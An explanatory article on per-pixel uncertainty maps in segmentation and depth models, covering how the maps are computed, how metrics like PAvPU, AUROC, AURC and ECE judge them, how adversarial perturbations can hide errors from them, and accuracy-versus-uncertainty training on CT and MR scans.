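# Per-pixel uncertainty in segmentation and depth models, and whether it marks the wrong pixels under adversarial attack

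## Uncertainty maps, wrong pixels and adversarial perturbations

A segmentation model assigns each pixel of an image to a class or an object, and a depth model estimates the distance to whatever appears at each pixel. Many of these models can also output an uncertainty map, which shows how uncertain the prediction is at each pixel. People want these maps because they hope the high values will fall on the mistakes. A clinician could then recheck only the marked part of a tumour outline.

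*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), whose vocabulary much of the later literature uses, opens with a crash in May 2016. The perception component of an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and the crash was the first fatal one involving such a system. Kendall and Gal suggest that the system might have avoided it by assigning high uncertainty to the error. This is plausible, but it assumes that uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. That assumption is much less safe under an adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately alters the image to make the model fail, because the attacker may be able to choose an alteration that leaves the uncertainty low.

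### The tasks

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel in an image one class from a fixed list, such as road, pavement, car and sky. The network computes a score for every class at every pixel, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The class with the largest number is the prediction. A pixel is wrong when its predicted class differs from the reference label, which usually comes from a human annotator. In medicine the reference varies, because two experts rarely draw the same outline around an organ. In *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation*, Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues (2024) therefore count a deviation as wrong only if it is larger than roughly the difference between experts' outlines.

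Promptable segmentation has no fixed list of classes. The model takes an image and a prompt that indicates what to segment, and it outputs a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the indicated thing. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAM, the best-known model of this type, which takes points, boxes or rough masks as prompts. A click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM can return three candidate masks, each with a single confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how well the mask overlaps the true object. SAM 2 extended the method to video. With SAM 3, a user can type a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", or supply an example, and get a separate mask for every matching object (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*). Earlier versions returned one object per prompt. Meta, which develops these models, has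 since released SAM 3.1, which processes all the tracked objects in a video together.

One score per mask is a poor substitute for an uncertainty map because it cannot show where the mask is wrong. A mask can be good over most of an object and bad along one edge. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, call this problem "Mask-level Confidence Confusion" and replace SAM 2's decoder, the part that draws the mask, with one that also outputs a score for each pixel. Such a score could already be derived from SAM's decoder, which computes a foreground probability at each image location before producing the mask.

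A monocular depth model also takes a single image as input, and it predicts a distance for every pixel. Geometry alone can't determine distances from one image, because a small nearby object and a large distant one can look identical, so the model must rely on cues such as texture and perspective. Kendall and Gal expect confident estimates where the image has rich texture and strong vanishing lines, and very uncertain ones on a featureless wall. Because depth is continuous, a prediction is almost never exactly right, so a pixel counts as wrong only if its error exceeds a stated tolerance. With a stricter tolerance, more of the same predictions count as wrong.

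### From class probabilities to an uncertainty map

The commonest uncertainty value for a segmentation pixel is the entropy of its class probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), summed over the classes *c*.

Suppose the classes are road, pavement and grass. A pixel with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.11. A pixel with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of about 1.08, just under the maximum for three classes, ln 3 or 1.10. A SAM-style mask has only two outcomes, foreground and background, and rescaling the entropy to run from 0 to 1 is convenient. A foreground probability of 0.5 then gives 1, and a probability of 0.98 gives about 0.14. Computing the entropy at every pixel gives the map.

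Landgraf (2025), in *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, calls softmax values pseudo-probabilities because they are not calibrated. The softmax function does not ensure that about 98 per cent of the pixels with a top value of 0.98 are right.

Uncertainty also has different sources. Aleatoric, or data, uncertainty comes from the observation itself, such as sensor noise, blur, or a boundary that runs through the middle of a pixel, and more training images would not remove it. Epistemic, or model, uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data would reduce it. In Kendall and Gal's street scenes, aleatoric values rise at object boundaries and on distant objects, while epistemic values rise on pixels that are hard to interpret. In one case their model missed a footpath, and only the epistemic values rose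 there.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires predictions for the same pixel from several plausible versions of the model. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, and a remainder that measures how far the predictions disagree, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Jebril, Pinetz and colleagues (2026) give a weighted form of this standard formula in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation*. If, for example, one network assigns a probability of 0.98 to road and another assigns 0.98 to pavement, each giving 0.01 to both remaining classes, the averaged prediction is 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.74. Each network alone has an entropy of only 0.11, so 0.63 of the total is disagreement. If both networks had output 0.495, 0.495 and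 0.01, the total would still be 0.74, but all of it would be aleatoric.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Landgraf cites work by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two were strongly correlated, and he drops the distinction for most of his thesis. The distinction still matters for attacked images, because Kendall and Gal argue that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. It is less clear whether an attacked image is unlike the training data in the relevant sense, since a person may see no difference between it and the original.

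Four techniques produce most of the maps in this literature.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps it on afterwards, so repeated runs on the same image give slightly different outputs. The average of these outputs gives the entropy at each pixel, and their spread gives the disagreement. The drawback is that each image needs many runs. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) used 100 per image in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*.

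A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random starting points. Comparing their outputs gives the uncertainty map. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) describes ensembles as not truly Bayesian, because each network settles in its own local optimum, but says they can serve as a rough approximation. Landgraf reports that researchers generally regard them as the state of the art for estimating uncertainty. They take a lot of computation, because each network must be trained and run separately.

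*Variational Bayesian layers* replace fixed weights with probability distributions, commonly Gaussians whose centre and width the network learns. Each run draws new weights, and the spread of predictions across runs gives the uncertainty map. Mody and colleagues use a version called FlipOut, which saves computation by drawing one random sample per batch and varying it with random signs. Zhou and colleagues place distributions on the decoder's internal features instead, and can compute the uncertainty by formula, without sampling.

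A *directly predicted variance* is an extra output of the network. A depth model, for example, returns a distance and a variance at each pixel in one pass. It learns the variance through a suitable training loss, without uncertainty labels. This captures aleatoric uncertainty only. Kendall and Gal combine it with dropout by adding the variance of the sampled depths to the average predicted variance. If three runs put a pixel at 9, 10 and 11 metres, and each predicts a variance of 0.5, the total is 0.67 + 0.5, or about 1.17 square metres. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cautions that both terms only approximate the true uncertainties and that their faithfulness needs testing.

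### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, within a set limit, chosen to make the model fail. The limit, called the perturbation budget and usually written ε, often caps the change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8, which is hard to notice. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) distinguishes such perturbations from common corruptions, like random noise of a given severity. An adversarial perturbation is found by a search against a particular model, whereas corruptions and natural shifts, such as a new camera or a new hospital, do not depend on the model.

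The search generally follows the gradient. In training, an optimiser computes how the loss (the measure of error) changes with each weight, and moves the weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and moves the pixels to increase it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

altered image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image).

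A single-step attack moves every pixel value by the full budget, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes repeated smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the budget. In their segmentation experiments, Ledda and colleagues allowed ε = 2/255 and took 100 steps of 0.001. Eight such steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget, so most of the 100 refine the perturbation within it. This refinement usually makes iterated attacks a more severe test than single-step ones.

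The loss for a model with per-pixel output typically adds up the errors of all pixels, and one perturbation can push thousands of them towards a wrong answer together. The output at a pixel also depends on the surrounding pixels, so the change that makes it wrong may lie some distance away, and checking the incorrectly predicted pixel itself for tampering may reveal nothing.

Adversarial attacks can alter an image in several ways. Pixel noise makes small changes across the whole image. A patch attack confines the change to a small region but allows almost anything inside it, like a printed sticker on a wall. Colour attacks recolour the image in a coordinated way. *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021) tests both additive noise with a budget of 8/255 and a transformation that shifts the colours of all pixels uniformly. A warp shifts the position of image content. Zhou and colleagues use small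 networks to generate recolourings, which shift the average and spread of the colour channels within each object, and warps, which displace each pixel up to a set distance. Since a warp also moves the object, they apply the same displacement to the reference mask; otherwise, correctly labelled pixels would count as wrong. Noise and displacement budgets measure different things, and robustness to one is little evidence of robustness to the other.

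Attacks also differ in their aim. A prediction-only attack tries only to make the output wrong. An uncertainty-targeting attack includes the uncertainty map in its objective and may also try to change the prediction. Ledda and colleagues distinguish an overconfidence attack, which lowers the uncertainty so that mistakes look reliable, from an underconfidence attack, which raises it until the user has to disregard the model.

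In image classification, Feinman and colleagues used the variance from Monte Carlo dropout to detect adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their detector caught 96 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also lowered the variance. It evaded the same detector 98 per cent of the time, though it needed a notably larger perturbation. A good result against an attack aimed only at the prediction is therefore weak evidence of how an uncertainty map will perform against an attacker who knows the map exists.

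The term "adversarial models" can be misleading because in some uncertainty papers, including the one by Jebril and colleagues, it means models with deliberately altered weights, and the images are unchanged.

### Why a wrong pixel can have low uncertainty

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across classes, regardless of which class is correct. If a road pixel has 0.98 on road, its entropy is 0.11. If an attack moves the 0.98 to pavement, the entropy is still 0.11, so the uncertainty map does not change at that pixel. During the shift, however, the pixel must pass through a point where the leading classes are equally likely and the entropy is high. Ledda and colleagues describe this sequence in attacks on classifiers, where uncertainty grows until the prediction flips from right to wrong, then falls as the wrong class gains probability. An attack that only just succeeds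 should therefore leave visibly high uncertainty in the map, but a stronger attack may remove it.

Epistemic uncertainty is low wherever all the sampled networks give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong, and networks with the same architecture and training data may well share a weakness. Depth models predict variance as a separate output from distance, so a perturbation can shift the distance by several metres while the variance stays small.

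Even without an attack, networks trained in the ordinary way are overconfident on incorrect predictions and so "fail silently", as Mody and colleagues note. An attacker deliberately searches for such failures.

An uncertainty map for an attacked image can be judged by what share of the pixels that the attack made wrong it marks, and by how many false alarms it raises. A pixel is marked if its uncertainty exceeds some threshold, and a false alarm is a marked pixel whose output is right. The share excludes pixels that were already wrong before the attack. Many of those lie along object edges, where uncertainty tends to be high anyway, so including them would make the map look better than it is.

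For example, a model might get 50,000 of an image's one million pixels wrong before an attack. The attack makes another 200,000 wrong and leaves 750,000 right. If the uncertainty map marks 150,000 of the newly wrong pixels and 75,000 of the right ones, it detects 75 per cent of the damage with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Lowering the threshold raises both figures, and a map that marks every pixel detects all of the damage with a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent. The same is true of a map whose values rise evenly across the image under attack. It may alert the user to a problem with the image, but it doesn't help the user find the wrong pixels.

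## How to measure whether an uncertainty map finds the wrong pixels

Once a threshold separates certain pixels from uncertain ones, every pixel in a segmented image belongs to one of four groups: right and certain, right and uncertain, wrong and certain, or wrong and uncertain. Ideally, the uncertain pixels would be exactly the wrong ones. Most scores in use summarise the number of pixels in each group, either at one threshold or across all thresholds, and the same map can do well on one score and badly on another.

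Take an invented image of 10,000 pixels. Before an attack, the model gets 500 of them wrong, and the map flags 800 pixels, of which 400 are wrong. After the attack, 4,000 pixels are wrong, and the map flags 1,000, of which 600 are wrong. The four counts follow:

| | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Right and certain | 9,100 | 5,600 |
| Right and uncertain | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong and certain | 100 | 3,400 |
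| Wrong and uncertain | 400 | 600 |

Recall is the share of wrong pixels that the map flags. It falls from 80 per cent on the clean image (400 of 500) to 15 per cent on the attacked one (600 of 4,000). Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rises from 50 per cent to 60 per cent. This rise does not mean the map has improved, because errors are eight times as common on the attacked image, and a flag placed at random would be correct 40 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

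### PAvPU

The best-known attempt to combine the four counts in a single number comes from Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*. Their Patch Accuracy vs Patch Uncertainty, or PAvPU, is the share of the image in the two desirable groups:

PAvPU = (right and certain + wrong and uncertain) / all pixels.

The uncertainty map scores (9,100 + 400) / 10,000, or 0.95, on the clean image and 0.62 on the attacked one. But a map that flags nothing also scores 0.95 on the clean image, because 95 per cent of the pixels are right and all of them count as certain. On the attacked image it scores 0.60, almost as much as the real map.

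Rearranging the formula shows that PAvPU equals the model's accuracy, plus the share of all pixels that are flagged correctly, minus the share flagged falsely. A map therefore scores higher than one that flags nothing only if more than half of its flags are correct. This is hard to achieve when only 5 per cent of pixels are wrong, and a map that finds four-fifths of the errors may still fall short.

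This happens with real models too. Mukhoti and Gal added dropout to DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation network, and tested it on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. Using entropy to measure uncertainty, Monte Carlo dropout flagged 90 per cent of the inaccurate patches and had a PAvPU of 0.79. Using mutual information, which is the part of the entropy due to disagreement between runs, it flagged only 67 per cent of them, but its PAvPU was higher, at 0.83. Their published figures imply that about 9 per cent of patches were inaccurate, so a map that flagged nothing would have scored about 0.91, higher than both.

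PAvPU also counts every correct but uncertain pixel as a failure, which conflicts somewhat with the principles that Mukhoti and Gal start from. They want a model to be right when it is confident, but they accept that it may be right or wrong when it is not. A model may have good reason to be unsure about a class it has seldom seen and still label it correctly.

They counted patches of 4 × 4 pixels, arguing that uncertainty appears in regions and that flagging whole regions is more useful. A patch was accurate if more than half of its pixels were right, and uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeded the mean on the validation images. A patch could therefore count as accurate with seven of its 16 pixels wrong. This matters for thin structures and object edges, and later work often counts single pixels instead.

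### What a useless map scores

A score is hard to read without knowing what a map unrelated to the errors would get. Let *a* be the share of pixels that are right and *c* the share that are certain. If the two properties are independent, a pixel is right and certain with probability *ac*, and wrong and uncertain with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). The chance level of PAvPU is the sum:

*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) = ½ + 2(*a* − ½)(*c* − ½).

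The second form shows that chance is 0.5 only if *a* or *c* is 0.5. In the example, chance is 0.878 on the clean image (*a* = 0.95, *c* = 0.92) and 0.58 on the attacked image (*a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.9).

The chance level of PAvPU depends on the model's accuracy and on the share of pixels the map marks as certain. For a model that is right on 90 per cent of pixels, chance runs from 10 if the map flags everything to 90 if it flags nothing, so a score of 55 could be far above or far below chance. Zhou and colleagues put chance at about 50 out of 100, and they judge their own decoder, which was trained without adversarial images and averages 55.4 on unfamiliar datasets, to be barely above it. Chance is 50 when half the pixels are marked as certain, but they average PAvPU over three fixed uncertainty thresholds, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which does not keep the share at one half. On two of their test datasets,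 DRAM and PIDRay, their adversarially trained model scores below 15, although its uncertainty ranks wrong pixels above right ones clearly better than chance. The likely explanation, which they also give, is that uncertainty rose across most of the image, so that even right pixels crossed the low thresholds.

*Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Ma, Rai and colleagues, 2024) focuses on chance agreement. Randomly assigned uncertainty still produces patches that are both accurate and certain, and their number depends on the model's accuracy, *a*. The paper proposes PAvPU Surplus, which subtracts the chance level from PAvPU and divides the result by √(*a*(1 − *a*)), the standard deviation of whether a pixel is right. The division compensates for the difficulty of finding errors when there are few. An uncertainty map unrelated to the errors scores zero on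 average. In the 10,000-pixel example, the surplus is 0.33 before the attack and 0.08 after it, which describes what happened much better than a fall from 0.95 to 0.62.

The correction can make a large difference for patches that straddle the edge of an object. In two of the networks that Ma and colleagues tested on Cityscapes, such patches had a PAvPU of about 0.85 but a surplus of almost exactly zero. This can happen when nearly all edge patches are both uncertain and inaccurate. The map then agrees with the errors most of the time but cannot distinguish accurate edge patches from inaccurate ones. The surplus also varied widely between classes, from 0.08 to 0.46 in one network, so Ma and colleagues want results for each class separately. A single threshold for the whole image can mark a rare class, such as pedestrians, as generally uncertain and still score well on roads and buildings.

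Subtracting chance also reverses the ranking of the two dropout maps. By the same calculation from Mukhoti and Gal's figures, the entropy map scored about 0.11 above its chance level and the mutual-information map about 0.08 above its own, so the entropy map, which found more of the errors, ranks higher.

Setting the threshold at the median uncertainty, as Ma and colleagues do, fixes chance at 0.5. (They attribute this choice to Mukhoti and Gal, who used the mean.) But the map must then flag half the pixels. If the model is 95 per cent accurate, a perfect map flags all the errors along with correct pixels that make up 45 per cent of the image, so its PAvPU is only 0.55.

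### Scores that use every threshold

Pixel AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Whatever the model's accuracy, the score is 1 if every wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than every correct one, and 0.5 if uncertainty is unrelated to error. Mody and colleagues draw the curve by lowering the threshold step by step and plotting the share of wrong pixels flagged against the share of correct pixels flagged.

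If the maps in the example had only two values, flagged and unflagged, their pixel AUROC would be 0.88 on the clean image and 0.54 on the attacked one. A real map has many values, so its AUROC could be higher or lower, depending on how it ranks pixels within the flagged and unflagged groups.

Mody and colleagues found that a network without Bayesian layers scored high on accuracy versus uncertainty (AvU), their version of PAvPU for voxels, the three-dimensional counterparts of pixels in a medical scan. It scored high because the many voxels that were both right and certain dominated the count. The curves, however, showed that this network was not the best at locating errors.

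When errors are rare, a map can have a high AUROC even though most of the pixels it flags are right. Suppose a map flags 90 per cent of wrong pixels and 10 per cent of right ones. On the clean image it produces 450 correct flags and 950 false ones, so about two thirds of the effort of checking them is wasted. Mody and colleagues therefore also plot precision against recall, which ignores correct voxels that the map marks as certain. The chance level for the area under this curve is the share of pixels that are wrong, which in the example rises from 0.05 to 0.40 under attack. Comparing the areas before and after an attack is therefore misleading unless each is reported with its chance level.

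The risk-coverage curve suits a system that can abstain, which means refusing to give an output at some pixels. It starts with all pixels, discards the most uncertain ones step by step, and plots the error rate among those that remain (the risk) against the share that remain (the coverage). AURC is the area under this curve, and lower is better. An unrelated map leaves the error rate unchanged at every coverage, so its AURC is simply the model's error rate, *e* = 1 − *a*. A perfect map discards all the errors first, and integrating its curve gives

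lowest possible AURC = *e* + (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*).

The minimum AURC is 0.001 for the clean image and 0.094 for the attacked one. Lower is better, so a map unrelated to the errors, which scores 0.05 on the clean image, beats a perfect map on the attacked image. A more accurate model lowers AURC even if its uncertainty orders the pixels no better, yet Zhou and colleagues offer AURC as evidence that their uncertainty improved independently of accuracy. A fairer measure is how far a map's AURC moves from the unrelated map's score towards the perfect map's. The two-valued map in the example covers 77 per cent of that distance on the clean image and 7 per cent on the attacked one.

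A correlation coefficient is the most direct measure of how well uncertainty corresponds to error. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relationship between the two is to a rising straight line, where error in segmentation is 1 for a wrong pixel and 0 for a right one. It is zero when the map is unrelated to the error. It also changes under nonlinear rescaling of the uncertainty. For example, taking the square root of every value changes Pearson's coefficient but not the order of the pixels or the AUROC. Spearman's coefficient uses only the ranks, so this rescaling does not affect it.

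The table collects the scores for the two-valued map. Chance here means a map that flags the same number of pixels at random.

| Score | Clean | Clean, by chance | Attacked | Attacked, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAvPU | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Wrong pixels flagged | 80% | 8% | 15% | 10% |
| Flags that are correct | 50% | 5% | 60% | 40% |
| Pixel AUROC | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.61 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
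| AURC (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

### Depth and the sparsification curve

In depth estimation an error has a size, so pixels don't need to be sorted into right and wrong. The sparsification curve is like the risk-coverage curve, but it plots the average error instead of the error rate. It shows how the average error of the remaining pixels changes as the most uncertain ones are removed step by step. A second curve, the oracle, shows the same thing when the pixels with the largest true errors are removed first, which is the best any map could do. The area between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), and it is zero if the map ranks the pixels in the same order as their errors.

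Four pixels with errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres have an average error of 2 metres. The oracle removes the 4-metre error first, and the average of the rest falls to 1.33 metres. If the uncertainty map ranks the 2-metre error as most uncertain and the 4-metre error second, its first removal leaves an average of 2 metres, so the gap between the map's average and the oracle's is 0.67 metres. After the second removal, the gap is zero because both have removed the same two pixels. If an attack then triples every error but leaves the uncertainty unchanged, the gap after the first removal triples to 2 metres, although the map orders the pixels exactly as well as before.

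*Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Xiang, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) argues that AUSE cannot fairly compare models of different accuracy, because it falls when either the uncertainty or the depth predictions improve. The paper compares one of its own models with an earlier method, LDU, on the driving dataset KITTI and the indoor dataset NYU Depth V2. The two models had nearly the same Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error, 0.68 and 0.67 on KITTI and 0.31 for both on NYU. Yet on each dataset, the model with more accurate depth had the lower AUSE. The paper's own model was more accurate on KITTI, where its AUSE was 0.24 against LDU's 0.33, and less accurate on NYU, where its AUSE was 0.15 against 0.13.

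Dividing both curves by their starting value would remove the effect of tripling every error, but it would not correct for an attack that changes how the errors are distributed, for example by greatly increasing them in one region and leaving the rest unchanged.

Xiang and colleagues recommend Spearman's coefficient instead. It is a sound choice for comparing models, but their own results suggest that it should not be used alone. They also computed an AUROC, counting a pixel as wrong if the larger of the predicted and true depths was at least 1.25 times the smaller. On NYU, the two models with equal Spearman correlations had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.56. The measures can disagree because Spearman's coefficient gives as much weight to the order of trivial errors as to whether serious ones stand out. AUROC measures only whether the serious ones stand out, but its value depends on the tolerance,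 so studies should report the tolerance too.

### Calibration and ranking

The expected calibration error, ECE, measures something else. One groups the pixels into bins by confidence, usually the probability of the predicted class, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its pixels that are right:

ECE = Σ (pixels in bin / all pixels) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|.

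If a model is 80 per cent confident in a bin of pixels and gets 80 per cent of them right, that bin adds nothing to the calibration error. Similarly, for depth, a 90 per cent interval should contain the true distance 90 per cent of the time.

A model can have a perfect ECE and an uncertainty map that doesn't help find the wrong pixels. This happens if the model gives every pixel in an image the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on that image. All the pixels then fall into one bin, where the average confidence equals the share of correct pixels, so the ECE is zero. But no pixel is more uncertain than any other, so every comparison between a wrong pixel and a correct one is a tie, and the pixel AUROC is 0.5. This is true at any accuracy. On the attacked image, a uniform confidence of 0.6 would give an ECE of zero without helping to locate any of the 4,000 errors.

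An uncertainty map can also separate right pixels from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every right pixel of the attacked image has a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one has 0.98, the pixel AUROC is 1, and a threshold between the two values finds every error without a false alarm. But only 60 per cent of the pixels are right, while the average confidence is 0.986, so the ECE is 0.39 with a single bin for confidences from 0.9 to 1.

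Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration after training, can greatly improve ECE without changing AUROC. It divides the class scores by a constant before the softmax, which, with two classes, changes the confidences but not the order of the pixels. When Mukhoti and Gal applied it to their three networks, the ECEs were nearly equal, at 0.018 without dropout and 0.016 and 0.017 with two kinds of dropout. Yet the same networks' entropy maps had flagged widely different shares of the inaccurate patches, at 71, 90 and 91 per cent.

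Mody and colleagues found that label smoothing improved calibration on head-and-neck CT scans but made the uncertainty map worse at finding wrong pixels. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1 to discourage overconfidence. The network trained this way had the lowest ECE of the 11 models they compared, 0.075 against 0.090 for the ordinary network, but also the lowest AUROC, 0.63 against 0.73. The same happened on scans from a different patient population, although on prostate scans label smoothing lost its advantage in ECE.

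Mody and colleagues argue that "uncertainty calibration", many papers' term for the match between uncertainty and error, is a misnomer. Calibration has historically referred to the probability of an event, and an uncertainty value is not a probability of being wrong. They propose "uncertainty-error correspondence" instead, and add that nobody has proved that reducing calibration error improves this correspondence.

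Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, its entropy can differ from its error rate. In a two-class problem, pixels with a foreground probability of 0.8 would be wrong 20 per cent of the time, but their entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.72. A score that penalises any gap between uncertainty and the error rate would wrongly report a large fault. Mody and colleagues reject one such score, the uncertainty calibration error, for this reason. The term "calibration" is still used loosely. For example, Zhou and colleagues list PAvPU, AURC and ECE together as calibration metrics.

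ECE is an average, so it can also hide miscalibration in parts of an image. If a model is 80 per cent confident everywhere, but right on every pixel in one half of the image and on 60 per cent of those in the other, its ECE is zero. Ma and colleagues similarly object that measuring calibration over a whole dataset can hide local problems, such as glare on a wet road or fog. An attack that damages only one region makes accuracy uneven in the same way.

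### Choosing scores for an attacked image

None of PAvPU, AURC, AUSE or ECE is enough on its own to show whether an uncertainty map still marks the wrong pixels under attack. The first three get worse when the attack makes the predictions worse, even if the map locates the errors as well as before. ECE detects that the model has become overconfident overall, but it doesn't measure whether the uncertain pixels are the wrong ones.

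Pixel AUROC comes closest to measuring whether an uncertainty map finds the wrong pixels, provided it is computed within each image. Pooling pixels from clean and attacked images can produce a good score even if the map doesn't locate the wrong pixels within any image. Suppose the map gives every pixel of the clean image an uncertainty of 0.1 and every pixel of the attacked image 0.9. The AUROC is 0.5 within each image but 0.75 over the pooled pixels, because most of the wrong pixels are in the attacked image.

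A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable map. If an attack halves every uncertainty value, the order of the pixels and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen beforehand may flag almost nothing. The user of a deployed system has no reference labels with which to choose a new one. The shares of wrong and right pixels flagged at a threshold fixed on clean images show what that user would see. If an attack leaves no pixel right, the share of wrong pixels flagged can still be calculated, but AUROC is undefined because it compares wrong pixels with right ones.

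Finally, counting pixels that were already wrong before the attack can make a map seem to find the attack's errors when it doesn't. The attacked image in the example has 4,000 wrong pixels, and the map flags 15 per cent of them, against 6.7 per cent of the right ones, which looks like a weak but real signal. Suppose the 500 pixels that were wrong before the attack are still wrong, and the map still flags 400 of them. Then it flags only 200 of the 3,500 pixels that the attack made wrong, or 5.7 per cent, which is slightly lower than the rate for right pixels.

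## Training experiments that tie uncertainty to segmentation errors

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for segmentation, penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability, but it does not compare the uncertainty map with the network's errors. Those errors are known during training because the images have reference labels, and several groups have used the errors as an extra training signal.

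### The accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss

The most direct approach is to train on the four counts used to compute PAvPU. The raw counts usually give the optimiser no gradient, because a pixel's uncertainty can rise without changing any of them until it crosses the threshold. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) replaces them with soft versions. Each pixel still belongs to one group, but it adds a fraction to that group's count. The fraction depends on *p*, the probability of the predicted class, and *u*, the entropy, which tanh scales to between 0 and 1. The examples in the table assume three classes, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two.

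| Group | Each pixel adds | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and certain | *p*(1 − tanh *u*) | *p* = 0.98, *u* = 0.11 | 0.871 |
| Right and uncertain | *p* tanh *u* | *p* = 0.50, *u* = 1.04 | 0.389 |
| Wrong and certain | (1 − *p*)(1 − tanh *u*) | *p* = 0.98, *u* = 0.11 | 0.018 |
| Wrong and uncertain | (1 − *p*) tanh *u* | *p* = 0.50, *u* = 1.04 | 0.389 |

The accuracy-versus-uncertainty (AvU) loss is the negative logarithm of the share in the two desirable groups:

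AvU loss = ln(1 + (right and uncertain + wrong and certain) / (right and certain + wrong and uncertain)).

For an image made up of the four example pixels, the loss is ln(1 + 0.407/1.260), or 0.28.

The soft counts give false alarms much more weight than missed errors. If training makes the right but uncertain pixel as certain as the one in the first row, the loss falls from 0.28 to 0.01. If it instead makes the wrong but certain pixel as uncertain as the one in the last row, the loss falls only to 0.21. The difference comes from the factor 1 − *p*, which gives the least weight to the mistakes that most need flagging. Because *p* is the largest class probability, it is close to 1 on a confident mistake, although Krishnan and Tickoo's intuition was that it approaches 0 when a prediction is inaccurate.

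The loss can even increase when the model becomes less confident at a wrong pixel. If *p* at that pixel drops from 0.98 to 0.90, its entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.39, but its contribution to the wrong-and-certain count more than triples, from 0.018 to 0.063, as long as the entropy stays below the threshold. Cross-entropy works against this because it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

To set the threshold, Krishnan and Tickoo first train for a few passes through the data without the AvU loss. They then take the midpoint between the average uncertainty of right predictions and that of wrong ones. Mody and colleagues instead average the loss over many thresholds, from zero to the highest possible entropy. Krishnan and Tickoo also tried using many thresholds, but this took more computation and gave similar results.

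The AvU loss is an addition to cross-entropy, with a weight α:

total loss = cross-entropy + α × AvU loss.

In segmentation, the weight α on the AvU loss has to be large, because cross-entropy sums over every voxel and class, while the AvU loss is usually below 1. Mody and colleagues tuned α on validation scans, raising it until the uncertainty map became clearly worse at finding errors, and settled on 100 for head-and-neck scans and 1,000 for prostate scans. Too large a weight can make the segmentation much worse. In an ordinary network without Bayesian layers, a weight of 1,000 raised the AUROC on head-and-neck test scans from 0.73 to 0.78, but lowered the Dice score, a 0-to-1 measure of overlap between predicted and reference outlines, from 0.84 to 0.62.

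Krishnan and Tickoo tested the loss on image classification only. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, it reduced the expected calibration error from 0.046 to 0.034 on clean images and from 0.315 to 0.232 under the strongest corruptions, such as heavy blur. On blurred images, their Bayesian networks trained with the loss were also more often uncertain when wrong than the other methods they compared. So the benefit can carry over to images unlike the training data, at least when the changes aren't adversarial.

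### Results on CT and MR scans

Mody and colleagues say they were the first to use the AvU loss for a task with an output at every pixel. Their network is a variant of the U-Net, in which an encoder compresses the scan and a decoder expands the result into a mask. They placed the Bayesian layers between the encoder and decoder.

The head and neck training set had 33 CT scans from an American clinical trial, and the first test set had 18 others from the same trial. The organs included the lower jaw, the brainstem and the salivary glands. Another 50 scans, from Chinese patients, were the unfamiliar test set. For the prostate, the training set had 66 MR scans, and the test scans were 34 from the same clinic and 50 from a different collection. Many scans in that collection were taken with a coil in the rectum, and some came from older machines that left dark shadows.

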